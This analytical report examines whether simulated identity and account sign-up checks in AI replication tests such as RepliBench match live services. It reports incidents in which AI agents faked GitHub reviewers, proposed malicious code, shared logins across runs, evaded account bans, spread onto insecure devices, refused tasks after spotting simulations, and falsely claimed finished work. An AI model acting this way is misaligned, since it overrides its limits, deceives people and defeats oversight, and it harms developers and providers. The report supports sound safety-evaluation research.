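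Late refusals are also weaker barriers than early ones. If an agent needs two hours to copy itself to a server at another provider, and the first provider closes the agent's account after three days, the closure removes one copy and leaves the other running. On the weak-barrier view, such a slow review would do little to prevent replication from starting.

Suspension could do more to limit growth. If 1,000 copies each ran on a server with its own account, and providers closed 5% of the accounts each day, the group would lose about 50 servers on the first day. To stay the same size, it would have to open about 50 new accounts a day, and each application would go through the bot defence, the risk score and perhaps a reviewer.

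## Simulated and commercial identity checks

An applicant who gets past a bot defence and a risk score may still face a KYC check. A commercial KYC check combines several smaller checks, but RepliBench's simulated one seems to include only two of them.

### The parts of a KYC check

Companies such as Entrust (which bought Onfido), Stripe and Persona sell identity checks to banks, shops and websites. The table compares the usual parts of these checks with RepliBench's know-your-customer (KYC) task, which requires a selfie and identity card for an invented person.

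| Part | What it should establish | In AISI's description of its task? |
|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | The identity document is genuine | Yes, in a simple form |
| Face match | The selfie shows the person on the document | Yes, in a simple form |
| Liveness | A live person was in front of the camera | No |
| Database lookup | Official or credit records contain this person | No |
| Sanctions screening | The person is not on a list of sanctioned people | No |
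| Human review | A member of staff has settled any doubts | No |

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) describe the first three parts as the core of remote identity validation. Liveness systems either judge an existing picture or video (passive) or prompt the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head (active).

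Vendors add a good deal to the basic parts. For documents, Stripe's *Verification checks* describes AI models, fixed rules, human reviewers and a frequently updated collection of known fakes. Entrust's developer guide, *Getting started*, lists lookups in several kinds of database, including US driving licence records. Entrust can also compare an applicant's face and document with those of a client's earlier applicants, but a mock that resets before each run has no earlier applicants to compare.

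The first two parts check only what the applicant submits. Liveness checks need evidence of what happened in front of the camera, and database lookups need records that someone else keeps. RepliBench's task leaves out these last two parts, which depend least on how good a picture looks.

There is no standard KYC check for a tester to copy. Stripe offers five types of check, and Entrust's clients assemble their own sequence of checks, so two banks with the same vendor can ask applicants for different things. A business can also set Plaid's identity product to look up the applicant's details first and request a document only if the lookup fails.

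### RepliBench's identity task since 2025

Every model failed the KYC task in April 2025. AISI published two of the cards the models had made and noted that many attempts were too simple. It concluded that models would face significant barriers in traditional finance "without human enablers", but expected better image generators to raise the scores.

AISI has not published a separate KYC score since then. Its trends report lists KYC checks among the skills RepliBench tests, but the success rate of over 60% for the two best models combines 11 evaluations. Even if the KYC task was one of the 11, both models could have failed it every time and still scored up to 91% overall (10 ÷ 11), so the combined rate doesn't show whether AISI's prediction came true.

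The best agents of late 2026 probably no longer fail a simple identity check on every attempt, because image generators and agents have both improved a great deal. However, they might refuse to try. AISI saw some models skip parts of tasks that seemed ethically dubious, and faking an identity could easily seem so, but AISI doesn't say whether this affected the KYC results.

### Sandboxes that return a chosen verdict

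A tester who wants something more realistic than a home-made mock might use an identity vendor's sandbox. These sandboxes reproduce the vendor's screens and replies very well, but most don't check the applicant's documents at all.

When a developer uses a test key with Stripe's identity product, the checks don't run but everything else happens as in live use, according to Stripe's *Create a VerificationSession*. Stripe's *Verify your users' identity documents* tells the developer to submit the application by choosing a ready-made test case.

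Entrust's sandbox ignores the content of uploaded files and bases its result on the applicant's name, according to *Getting Started*, the guide to Entrust's programming interface. An applicant with the surname "Consider" gets a result that calls for further attention, and almost any other surname gets a clear result, though a few other reserved names produce particular faults. An agent could therefore pass the check by uploading an unrelated photograph for an applicant named Jane Smith.

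Persona's *Why testing matters* explains what the company's sandbox can and cannot test. In the sandbox, the developer sets each check to pass or fail and can submit any photo as the document. The developer can test whether an applicant who fails the face match sees the right screen afterwards, but not whether a mismatched selfie would actually fail. The developer has to use the live product for that, and needs an expired document to test whether the live product rejects one.

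Plaid, which mainly connects apps to bank accounts, has a sandbox that mixes real and simulated identity checks. According to Plaid's *Testing in Sandbox*, the sandbox treats every document as genuine and reads it as belonging to Leslie Knope, a television character, so the document check passes if the applicant has typed her name and date of birth. The sandbox doesn't run selfie checks, but it screens names against real sanctions data, and its risk check is fully functional.

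| Sandbox | What decides the document check | What decides the selfie check |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | The test case the tester selects | The test case the tester selects |
| Entrust | The applicant's name | The applicant's name |
| Persona | The tester's settings | The tester's settings |
| Plaid | Whether the typed details match the test person | Nothing, because it doesn't run |

Plaid's mixture could produce false failures. An agent that invented a person would fail the document check, however good its pictures were, unless the tester had registered that person beforehand. The risk check may also flag repeated attempts from one device under different names, which are common in testing. An agent given ten attempts on one machine might therefore fail the later ones for reasons unrelated to its documents. Plaid suggests loosening the risk settings during tests.

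None of these sandboxes can show whether an agent's document would pass the live service's checks, but they let a tester see what the agent does after submitting it. In Persona's example, an applicant who passes the document and selfie checks but matches a name on a watchlist sees a waiting screen until a staff member decides. An agent might wait, apply again or report that it has an account, and a tester can see which it does without involving a bank.

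### How well commercial checks detect fakes

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on commercial systems at a facility in Maryland. In the second, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025, vendors submitted systems for three tracks. DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. It published the results without the vendors' names, though several of the better performers identified themselves.

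| Part tested in 2025 | Systems | Systems that stopped enough fakes or impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | 7 | 2 |
| Face match, against impostors with similar demographics | 16 | 7 |
| Liveness, active | 6 | 3 |
| Liveness, passive | 12 | 1 |

The document results were the worst. DHS used identity documents from Maryland and California and fakes supplied with help from a government investigators' laboratory. Only one system did well on both, and Microblink later identified itself as the maker. That system accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

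Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that another system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, which looks more like a fault than strictness. The sample was also small, with seven systems and documents from two states, and vendors chose whether to take part.

In the earlier round, DHS tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. It didn't release the detailed results, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, advice that is now in US government guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A limit as loose as 10% suggests that many of the products had higher error rates.

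Face matching works much better. The 2025 track used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, but three rejected more than half of genuine users. On the median system, impostors demographically similar to the person on the document succeeded 11 times as often as random ones. Even so, the vendor Shufti counted only 50 successes in 250,000 attempts against its system (0.02%), according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

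These impostor figures have limited relevance to RepliBench because they measure how well a system protects a real person whose document someone else is using, and RepliBench's applicant is not a real person.

Liveness systems varied most. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the standard for letting genuine people through, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks, missing 1.7% of them. One active system caught every attack but turned away 6% of genuine users. In the earlier round, the worst system missed 88% of one simple kind of attack, while the median system missed 2%.

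### The trade-off between fraud and convenience

Some of this variation reflects choices by the vendor or its client. A liveness system scores each picture, and one of them sets the score at which the system rejects the applicant. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also rejects more honest people.

The US standards agency NIST measured both sides of this trade-off. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine ones. Only a small percentage of the algorithms were notably good. The next table gives the result for the best algorithm on each kind of attack, for attacks that impersonate another person:

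| Setting | Result for the best algorithm, depending on the kind of attack |
|---|---|
| Rejects 1% of genuine people | Misses 0% to 13% of attacks |
| Misses 1% of attacks | Rejects 0.01% to 20% of genuine people |

The algorithms generally did worse at detecting people hiding their own identity, for example to enrol a second time under another name. With the convenient setting in the first row, even the best algorithm missed 62% of one kind of attack. NIST named the kinds of attack that several developers could detect and withheld the others. It also found that combining the scores of several algorithms usually worked better than using the best single one.

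A bank with a lot of fraud might accept the second setting, and NIST gives access to bank accounts as an example of where that makes sense. A business that badly wants new customers might choose the first. A tester who builds a mock liveness check also has to choose between them, and the choice could determine whether an agent passes.

NIST tested passive software on stored pictures and videos. It excluded active systems, special cameras and purely digital attacks, so the only attacks it covered were physical fakes that a person shows to a camera. An AI agent has no face or hands, so these error rates are at best a rough guide to how live systems would respond to an agent. The algorithms are also more than three years old, and both fakes and defences have changed since.

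### False passes from a partial check

The DHS figures give an idea of how much it matters that a mock leaves out a part. Suppose a live service uses the document system that accepts 13.8% of fakes and an active liveness system, also from the 2025 tests, that misses 3.3% of attacks. If the two make mistakes independently, then

share of fake applicants who pass both = 0.138 × 0.033 ≈ 0.46%

A mock that copied only the document system would accept 13.8%, about 30 times as many. The gap is just as striking in pass@10 scores:

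| Check | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | 13.8% | 77% |
| Document and liveness | 0.46% | 4.5% |

So an agent could get a respectable pass@10 score against the mock and almost always fail against the live service. Database lookups would lower its chances further, because an invented person shouldn't appear in official records. The calculation is only an illustration, since the rates come from fakes that people made for DHS. An agent's fakes could be better or worse, and a convincing applicant might be more likely than average to get past both parts.

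These figures also bear on the ruling-out view, which holds only if the live service is at least as strict as the simulation. A complete commercial check is probably stricter than RepliBench's simple one because it has more parts, but its document check alone may not be. Some commercial systems accepted more than a tenth of the fakes DHS gave them, and a home-made check could easily be stricter than that. The crude cards in AISI's results would presumably have failed almost anywhere, but a mock service's rejection of a better card would be weaker evidence that a bank would reject it too.

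### Genuine applicants who fail

Live checks also reject real people, at rates that depend on factors missing from a mock. Howard and colleagues, one of whom works at DHS, recruited 634 volunteers in September 2024 and ran their selfies, taken on three models of smartphone, through nine commercial passive liveness systems. The vendors had aimed to reject 1% of genuine users.

| Conditions | Average share of genuine users rejected | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
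|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, staff guiding the user | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Good lighting, app takes the picture by itself | 8% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, staff guiding the user | 14% | 1 of 9 |

A few poor systems raise the averages, but the medians were 0%, 2% and 4%. One system accepted essentially everyone in office light but rejected 66% of similar volunteers on one phone in the dark. Howard and colleagues estimated that, for a given system, low light multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four and automatic capture by about two.

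Most people apply for accounts at home using an app that takes the picture, so the middle row is probably closest to ordinary use. If a live service rejects 8% of honest customers at this step alone, an agent's failure there does not always mean the service detected a fake. Testers could allow for this by comparing an agent's success rate with that of genuine applicants instead of with 100%.

Simulated identity checks are usually more consistent than live ones, giving the same picture the same verdict every time. This makes a test easy to repeat but hides how much a single result on the live service may depend on chance.

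### Generated documents in reported fraud

Criminals were using AI-generated documents before AISI published RepliBench. On 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, alerted banks to fraud involving deepfake media, which is realistic but false pictures, video, audio or text made with AI. ICBA's *FinCEN warns banks about deepfake fraud schemes* (2024) says that banks had sent FinCEN more reports of suspected cases, particularly of fraudulent identity documents. The reports indicated that fraudsters had used generative AI to open accounts and move money through them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

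People with image generators apparently got past some live checks months before AISI reported that every model had failed a simple one. The most likely explanation is that a person can choose the tools, notice when a picture looks wrong and start again, which the models of early 2025 did badly. This fits AISI's remark about human enablers. It also means that the failures in RepliBench were probably due more to the limits of those agents than to the limits of the technology. Agents have since become much better at using tools and checking their own work.

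The reports can't show how often such fraud succeeds, because banks report only the cases they notice. Suppose two banks each report 90 fake applicants. If the first received 100 and the second received 1,000, the first let through 10% and the second 91%. A rise in reports could come from more attempts, better detection or both. FinCEN's alert is good evidence that live checks sometimes fail, but a tester couldn't use it to set a mock's acceptance rate.

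### Providers that don't have to check

A simulated service that checks identity can be much stricter than the real one if the real one has no such check. Cloud providers usually have none and rarely ask customers for documents.

Some countries' laws require more, such as India's rules for AWS. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American providers of rented computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department had not finalized it by mid-2025. The proposal would not require providers in other countries to check customers who rent directly from them.

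Because the rule is still only a proposal, American cloud providers largely decide how closely to check a new customer. An agent that failed RepliBench's KYC task might therefore still get a server from one of them without showing a document. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude from the failure that the agent could not open a cloud account. AISI avoids this mistake by describing the task as a test of access to traditional finance.

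Cloud sign-up is still connected to bank identity checks, because a cloud provider usually wants a payment card, and the bank that issued the card will normally have checked its holder. An agent that can't pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check may therefore be unable to pay the cloud provider, even if the provider never runs such a check itself. A simulated sign-up that gives the agent a working card skips both the bank's identity check and the cloud provider's own decisions about the sign-up.

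## Whether retries and other routes get an agent past a refusal

An agent that a provider refuses can apply again, try another provider or get help from a person. The overstatement and weak-barrier views disagree most about how much these options help. Much depends on whether the second attempt gets a new decision or the same one as before.

### The arithmetic of ten attempts

Suppose an agent wants an account at a small hosting company and has to get past three gates. It fills in the form correctly 90% of the time. The risk score is low enough in 30% of cases, and a member of staff then approves 40% of the applicants who are left. All three figures are invented. For a single attempt,

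chance of success = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108

If the agent makes ten attempts and each is independent of the others,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.108)^10 ≈ 0.68

So an agent that fails about nine times out of ten would still probably get an account, which is what the weak-barrier view predicts.

But suppose the agent uses the same identity, device and card every time, and the company recognises them and repeats its first verdict. The chance of success after ten attempts is then still 0.108. A live provider is likely to be somewhere between these extremes, because a retry can change some results and not others:

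| What a retry can change | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| All three results | 68% |
| The form and the staff decision, but not the risk score | 30% |
| Only the form | 12% |
| Nothing | 11% |

A single check whose result never changes is enough to make most retries useless. In the second row, the agent has at most a 30% chance of success, however often it applies, because 70% of the time it has a bad risk score that retrying doesn't change.

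A refusal can also make the next attempt less likely to succeed. If each refusal halved the agent's chance at the next attempt, ten attempts would give it only about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once, and more than half of that would come from the first attempt.

If attempts are independent, an agent needs about nine applications on average to get one account (1 ÷ 0.108). That may be manageable for an agent that wants one server, but a thousand copies that each wanted an account would need more than 9,000 applications, and the company would have to not notice that the applications were connected.

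### How providers connect one attempt with another

Providers compare a new application with earlier ones and can look for the same contact details, payment card, device or network, or for a batch of applications that follow a pattern. WorkOS sells sign-up protection, and its blog post *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) describes a product that identifies a device by more than 20 characteristics and can show when one device is using many accounts.

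A firm that serves many businesses, as Stripe does, can link attempts across all of them, so an agent that switched hosting companies might still have its bad record at the new one.

No provider can link repeat attempts perfectly. Families share computers and students share networks, so a company that refused everyone who matched an earlier applicant on one detail would lose honest customers. It has to decide how close a match justifies a refusal, and some repeat applicants will not match closely enough to be caught.

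If a mock keeps no record of earlier attempts, the top row of the table applies, whatever the live provider does. Pass@10 scores normally work this way, since each of the ten attempts starts from a clean copy of the test. RepliBench's scores favoured the agents in this respect. Even so, RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) concluded that the models tested were not yet a credible threat.

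A mock can easily store each applicant's details and give the same verdict when the applicant reappears, but it is much harder to know which details a real provider compares. A tester could therefore run the ten attempts once with this memory on and once with it off. An agent that succeeds only with the memory off is relying on the provider not to recognise it.

### What happened on GitHub in July 2026

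The incident that led AISI to tighten its limits on internet access also produced a rare record of agents facing a live platform's sign-up checks. AISI had given seven models a cyber challenge in 122 runs. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI reports that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that it had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

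In the most serious run, an agent wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source project would give it a way into the system it was supposed to attack. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent opened multiple accounts despite GitHub's bot detection.

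Some of the controls that the agents met across the ten runs worked much better than others:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| GitHub's sign-up checks | Stopped an early attempt, but the agent opened accounts later |
| Sign-up puzzles on other sites | Mostly failed; one at PyPI, a library of Python software, held on the only recorded attempt |
| GitHub's action against abusive accounts | Suspended one account, and the agent appealed |
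| GitHub's hold on automated checks for new contributors | Held |
| Other users of the project | A student spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer |
| The project's maintainer | Refused the code |
| AISI's security monitoring | Raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the activity began |

The sign-up checks fit well with the view that such checks are weak barriers. GitHub refused the agent once, the agent tried again, and the earlier refusal did not affect the retry. A mock that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a failure.

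The agents also helped one another, although test runs are supposed to be independent. Agents in separate runs found each other through GitHub and shared logins, and, according to The Record, one wrote rules for the others, including advice not to use up their shared rate limit. If ten runs can share accounts, one successful sign-up may be enough for all of them, whereas in a sealed simulation each run would have to open its own account.

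The controls that held mostly depended on people. In one case, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas argued with an AI agent without knowing it was one. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) says that he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts contradicted him, then confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

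The incident shows that agents can get past one of the easier sign-up checks on the internet, partly by persisting, but it doesn't predict how they would fare at a bank. A GitHub account is free and requires an email address but no identity document. GitHub risks little by accepting a bad customer, at least until the customer does something harmful. A bank has to verify who its client is and can lose money if it gets this wrong.

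AISI had asked the agents to solve a cyber challenge, and most runs never involved a sign-up page, so 10 out of 122 is not a success rate for opening accounts. The agents may also have persisted partly because of their instructions. A reader commenting on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the test's prompt as including an instruction not to give up if the first approach failed.

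### 2,256 accounts on one platform

A case from April 2026 involved far more retries. MuleRun, which runs a platform where people use AI agents, gives new users some free credit. Its post *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality* (2026) describes how one man in the Philippines used a system of agents to register 2,256 accounts over eight months. An AI agent wrote the post in a joking tone, and no outside source confirms its figures, so they are best treated as the company's claims.

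The system relied on the free credit. An agent in charge of the system's code ran on one account until the credit ran out, then restarted on another account with notes from the previous session. It did this 219 times. At its peak, the system opened an account about every 24 seconds. The owner estimated that the free services the system used, from MuleRun and others, were worth $5,000 to $10,000 a month.

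For a long time, banning accounts achieved very little. MuleRun blocked one group of sign-ups, and a slightly different group appeared within days. After one large round of bans, the controlling agent changed the system's methods within hours, while the owner was asleep.

MuleRun stopped the controlling agent by linking the accounts. It noticed two suspicious batches, totaling 885 accounts, and traced what they had in common with earlier ones. It then banned all 2,256 accounts and shut down everything running on them. The agent could not start a 220th session because no remaining account had enough credit.

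This case supports both views. The retries worked for eight months, and an observer in March 2026 could reasonably have thought that refusals hardly mattered. Then the company connected the attempts and removed every account in one decision, which moved the system from the top row of the earlier table to the bottom one. However, the system also had accounts or access keys at ten other AI platforms. The post says in one place that the system shifted its efforts to some of them and in another that it had stopped functioning, so it isn't clear how much survived.

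The case is limited evidence about agents acting on their own, for two reasons. The accounts were free, so the system never had to get a payment accepted. A person also set up the system, chose its goals, and sent it messages that included orders to create more accounts. He could have paid for a server at any time, which an agent without money or a bank account could not do.

MuleRun sells the labour of an AI agent, and that agent refused about 70% of the system's tasks because they looked like abuse. Simulated cloud providers don't usually have this obstacle, since a rented server runs whatever the customer installs on it.

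Companies also openly give agents real businesses to run, but these trials can skip the sign-up step. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude manage a small automated shop for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop was in Anthropic's own office, so Claude did not have to persuade a landlord to accept it as a tenant. A trial like this can show whether an agent handles stock and money sensibly once it has a business, but not whether it could have got the business without its developer.

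### What a human helper changes

A helper can be worth more than any number of retries. Take the hosting company again, and suppose a person with a good payment history lends the agent enough of it to pass the risk score every time. The chance of success in one attempt becomes

0.9 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.36

This is more than three times as high as before, and it doesn't depend on the company forgetting anything. If the attempts are also independent, ten of them give a 99% chance of at least one success.

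A human helper therefore matters most with providers where retries are useless. An agent can't change a risk score by reapplying with the same details, but a person with better details can get a different score. AISI presumably had this in mind when it mentioned human enablers.

Agents may not find it easy to get help from people. In July 2026 the Mythos 5 agent tried to win people over by deceiving them, and the maintainer refused its code. The simulated people in RepliBench sometimes gave models money, but unlike real people, they had no savings to lose. An agent doesn't have to persuade someone who is already willing to help, such as MuleRun's user, who was enthusiastic about his agents.

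A helper also makes an agent easier to stop. The helper can lose interest, and the police can identify and find them. If a thousand servers are on one person's account, the provider can close them all at once. A helper would probably get a few copies started, but a large population could not rely on that help unless there were many helpers.

Testers could measure whether human help gets an agent past a refusal by scoring each task twice, once with the agent alone and once with a person who does a fixed list of things for it, such as answering a phone call or paying a bill. RepliBench's published scores cover only the agent working alone.

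### Less careful providers and services built for agents

A test using a mock of AWS only shows how an agent might fare with AWS, but an agent that is refused there can try other providers. Suppose five hosting companies each independently have a 10.8% chance of accepting the agent. The chance that at least one accepts it is about 44%. If one of the five is careless and accepts it 60% of the time, the chance rises to 75%. A tester who copies only a typical provider will therefore underestimate the agent's chance of being accepted somewhere.

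This assumes the companies decide separately. If all five buy their fraud checks from the same firm, their decisions will tend to agree, and the agent's chance of finding a willing one falls back towards 11%. The careless company probably wouldn't use that firm, though, or would ignore its advice.

The evidence on how much lighter the lightest checks are than others is poor. The same system had 887 accounts at MuleRun, 25 at another agent platform and four at GitHub. This could reflect large differences in the checks, or the owner may have wanted more accounts at MuleRun because most of his agents worked there.

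Some services now expect their customers to use agents, and this changes which barriers agents face. Signs that a visitor is a program count against it on an ordinary sign-up page but may not matter on a platform built for agents. MuleRun, for example, sells automated work and objected to one person taking free credit 2,256 times, not to the automation.

A payment service for agents might let a customer who has passed a KYC identity check give an agent a card with a $200 limit. The agent would not face the check itself, because the firm would already have checked its owner. This would remove the barrier that stopped every model in RepliBench, but only for agents with a willing owner. The firm would also know whom to contact if something went wrong, and could cancel the card.

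Services like this would make a person's help more useful but no less necessary. They could also cause older tests to fail agents wrongly, because those tests make the agent go through a sign-up that its owner would already have handled.

### Replication without a cloud account

All the routes so far end with a company agreeing to serve the agent. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, studied whether small AI models could instead spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, by taking over those with poor security. None of the refusals discussed so far would apply, because the agent would run without the device owners' knowledge and would not open an account, show a card or ask for a quota.

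Their October 2026 study tested parts of this separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The split model ran at 0.39 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a second, so it would take about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens.

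The closest thing to a full test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. An agent started on one of them and had to reach the others and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

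Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The ten attempts in the hosting example were either independent or all the same, but these retries improved because the agent had a record of earlier failures while the devices had no such record.

The test was itself a simulation, and its devices let the agent in without a login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A mock cloud provider with no risk score has the same kind of gap, so results there should also be read as an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and pointed out that the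 researchers' software had launched the agents and told them to spread.

Kurtzer's criticism describes the set-up fairly, but it doesn't show that the barrier left out of the test is a strong one. Poorly secured devices are common. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that a criminal network called Kimwolf took over more than two million, most of them off-brand television boxes. The study did not measure how often an AI agent could get in without the researchers' help, so that remains an open question.

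A more serious difficulty is that the models able to complete the test were too big to run on the simulated devices, so GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server. Anyone attempting this in the real world would also need such a server, and might have to rent it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, which covers an earlier experiment, quotes an expert who said that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too many resources to spread this way. So the agents most likely to handle a cloud provider's forms are also the ones that most need a provider's servers. That would change if small models reached GLM-5.2's level.

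Without a provider, there would also be nobody to close the accounts. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow by about 26% a day, and defenders would have to clean up about 21% of the devices each day to keep it steady (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26). Internet providers could help, because the copies would send large files between devices that normally have no contact. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to spread through and to prepare for replicators that "are here to stay".

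This route provides very little computing power. According to Stanciuc, a network as large as Kimwolf would have about the same computing power as 40 H100s, Nvidia's high-end data-centre processors, or roughly one H100 for every 50,000 hijacked devices. An agent that got a cloud provider to approve even one server with an H100 would gain as much computing power as tens of thousands of television boxes would give it. An agent that wanted to run many capable copies of itself would therefore still have a strong reason to apply for a cloud account.

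## How agents behave when they notice or wrongly assume a simulation

A crude simulation can change what an agent is willing to do as well as how hard its task is. In RepliBench, AISI saw some models skip ethically dubious steps, while others noticed that their environment was simulated and then refused to complete the task. Others claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. AISI gave no figures for this but warned that it could distort measurements of ability.

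Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simulation awareness is the recognition that the services or people around it are not real. An agent can have one without the other. In a hacking contest, for example, it may recognize that it is being tested and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that the GitHub page it has opened is real.

### Refusals that look like inability

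Suppose an agent could open an account with a live provider in 30% of attempts, and a mock is exactly as hard as the live service. The agent sometimes notices the mock and refuses to go on. If r is the share of runs in which it refuses, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × (1 − r))^10

| Share of runs refused | pass@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 26% |
| All | 0% |

Occasional refusals have little effect on a pass@10 score, which requires only one success in ten attempts. But all ten attempts start from the same copy of the test, with the same clues that it is a simulation, so an agent that refuses once will probably refuse most of the time. If the agent fails because of these refusals but would not have refused on the live service, the result is a false fail.

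Leaving out fraud scoring, account review and much else makes a mock service easier to recognise as fake. This is a problem for the ruling-out view, under which testers can leave these features out because each omission only makes the task easier. If an agent stops because the bank is obviously fake, the test doesn't show how it would do at a real one.

### What gives a simulated service away

Some clues that reveal a test are unrelated to the simulated service. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings by Needham and colleagues that models notice testing jargon, unusually formal exchanges and the presence of a tool for submitting an answer. A real customer of a cloud provider has no such tool. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that larger models depend less on a prompt's layout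 and more on its content, so tidying up the wording will probably help less as models improve.

Agents can also recognize a simulation because it was built carelessly. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that worked out that their habitat was simulated. Equipment readings started at zero because the plant had never run, the crew had placeholder names, and the clock stood still. The researchers then ran the plant for 24 simulated hours beforehand, gave the crew the names of living astronauts, and made each tool call move the clock forward slightly. After these changes, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports, although the researchers note that this doesn't prove the agents believed it was real.

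The repair to the clock may not keep working. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. It has a label for agents that treat their environment as simulated mostly because they notice the clock advancing with each tool call.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AISI had a language model improvise the replies of every outside service. The agent being tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, correctly identified a programming error in a simulated CAPTCHA on a sign-up page. It also reported faults that weren't there. For example, it claimed that a file's fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents, was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. The testers gave the improvising model tools for calculating such codes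 and told it to go back and correct any mistake the agent noticed.

A more realistic simulation can't remove every clue that an agent is being tested, because the task itself may be one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment and test awareness caused by the task. RepliBench's identity check is an example of the second. Few people ask an assistant to fake an identity, so an agent could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the bank's web page was.

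### What changes when testers add realism

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made simulated scenarios more convincing and measured how the models behaved. They used Petri, a testing program in which an AI model called the auditor plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tools. In the more realistic setup, a copy of the tested model criticised each of the auditor's moves before it took effect. The auditor then revised the move, and the copy chose whichever of the two versions looked more like ordinary use.

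One of their experiments used 157 scenarios, three Claude models and 11 rounds of criticism for each move. A judging model scored every run for signs that the tested model had noticed the test, and for concerning behaviour such as deception or helping with harm. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0% to 100%:

| Model | Stated awareness, ordinary version | Stated awareness, realistic version | Concerning behaviour, ordinary version | Concerning behaviour, realistic version |
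|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 2% | 23% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Opus 4.7 | 19% | under 1% | 14% | 16% |

The change in Opus 4.7's behaviour is small enough to be chance, but the other two models behaved noticeably worse when the scenario looked more real. This is probably partly because models behave better when they suspect a test, but the extra realism also changed what the models were asked to do. Sonnet 4.6 refused the ordinary versions, which tended to state the harm openly, but when the realistic versions hid the harm in routine work, it often went along even after it had noted the problem in its reasoning.

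In a second experiment, with 149 scenarios and four models, concerning behaviour was more common in the realistic versions than in the ordinary ones for three models, but less common for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the ordinary versions was drastic action nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator about blatant wrongdoing. The realistic versions contained less blatant wrongdoing, so it had less to react to. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, together with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut sabotage to almost nothing. Since even the direction of the change varies, no simple correction factor can be used to predict live behaviour from mock tests.

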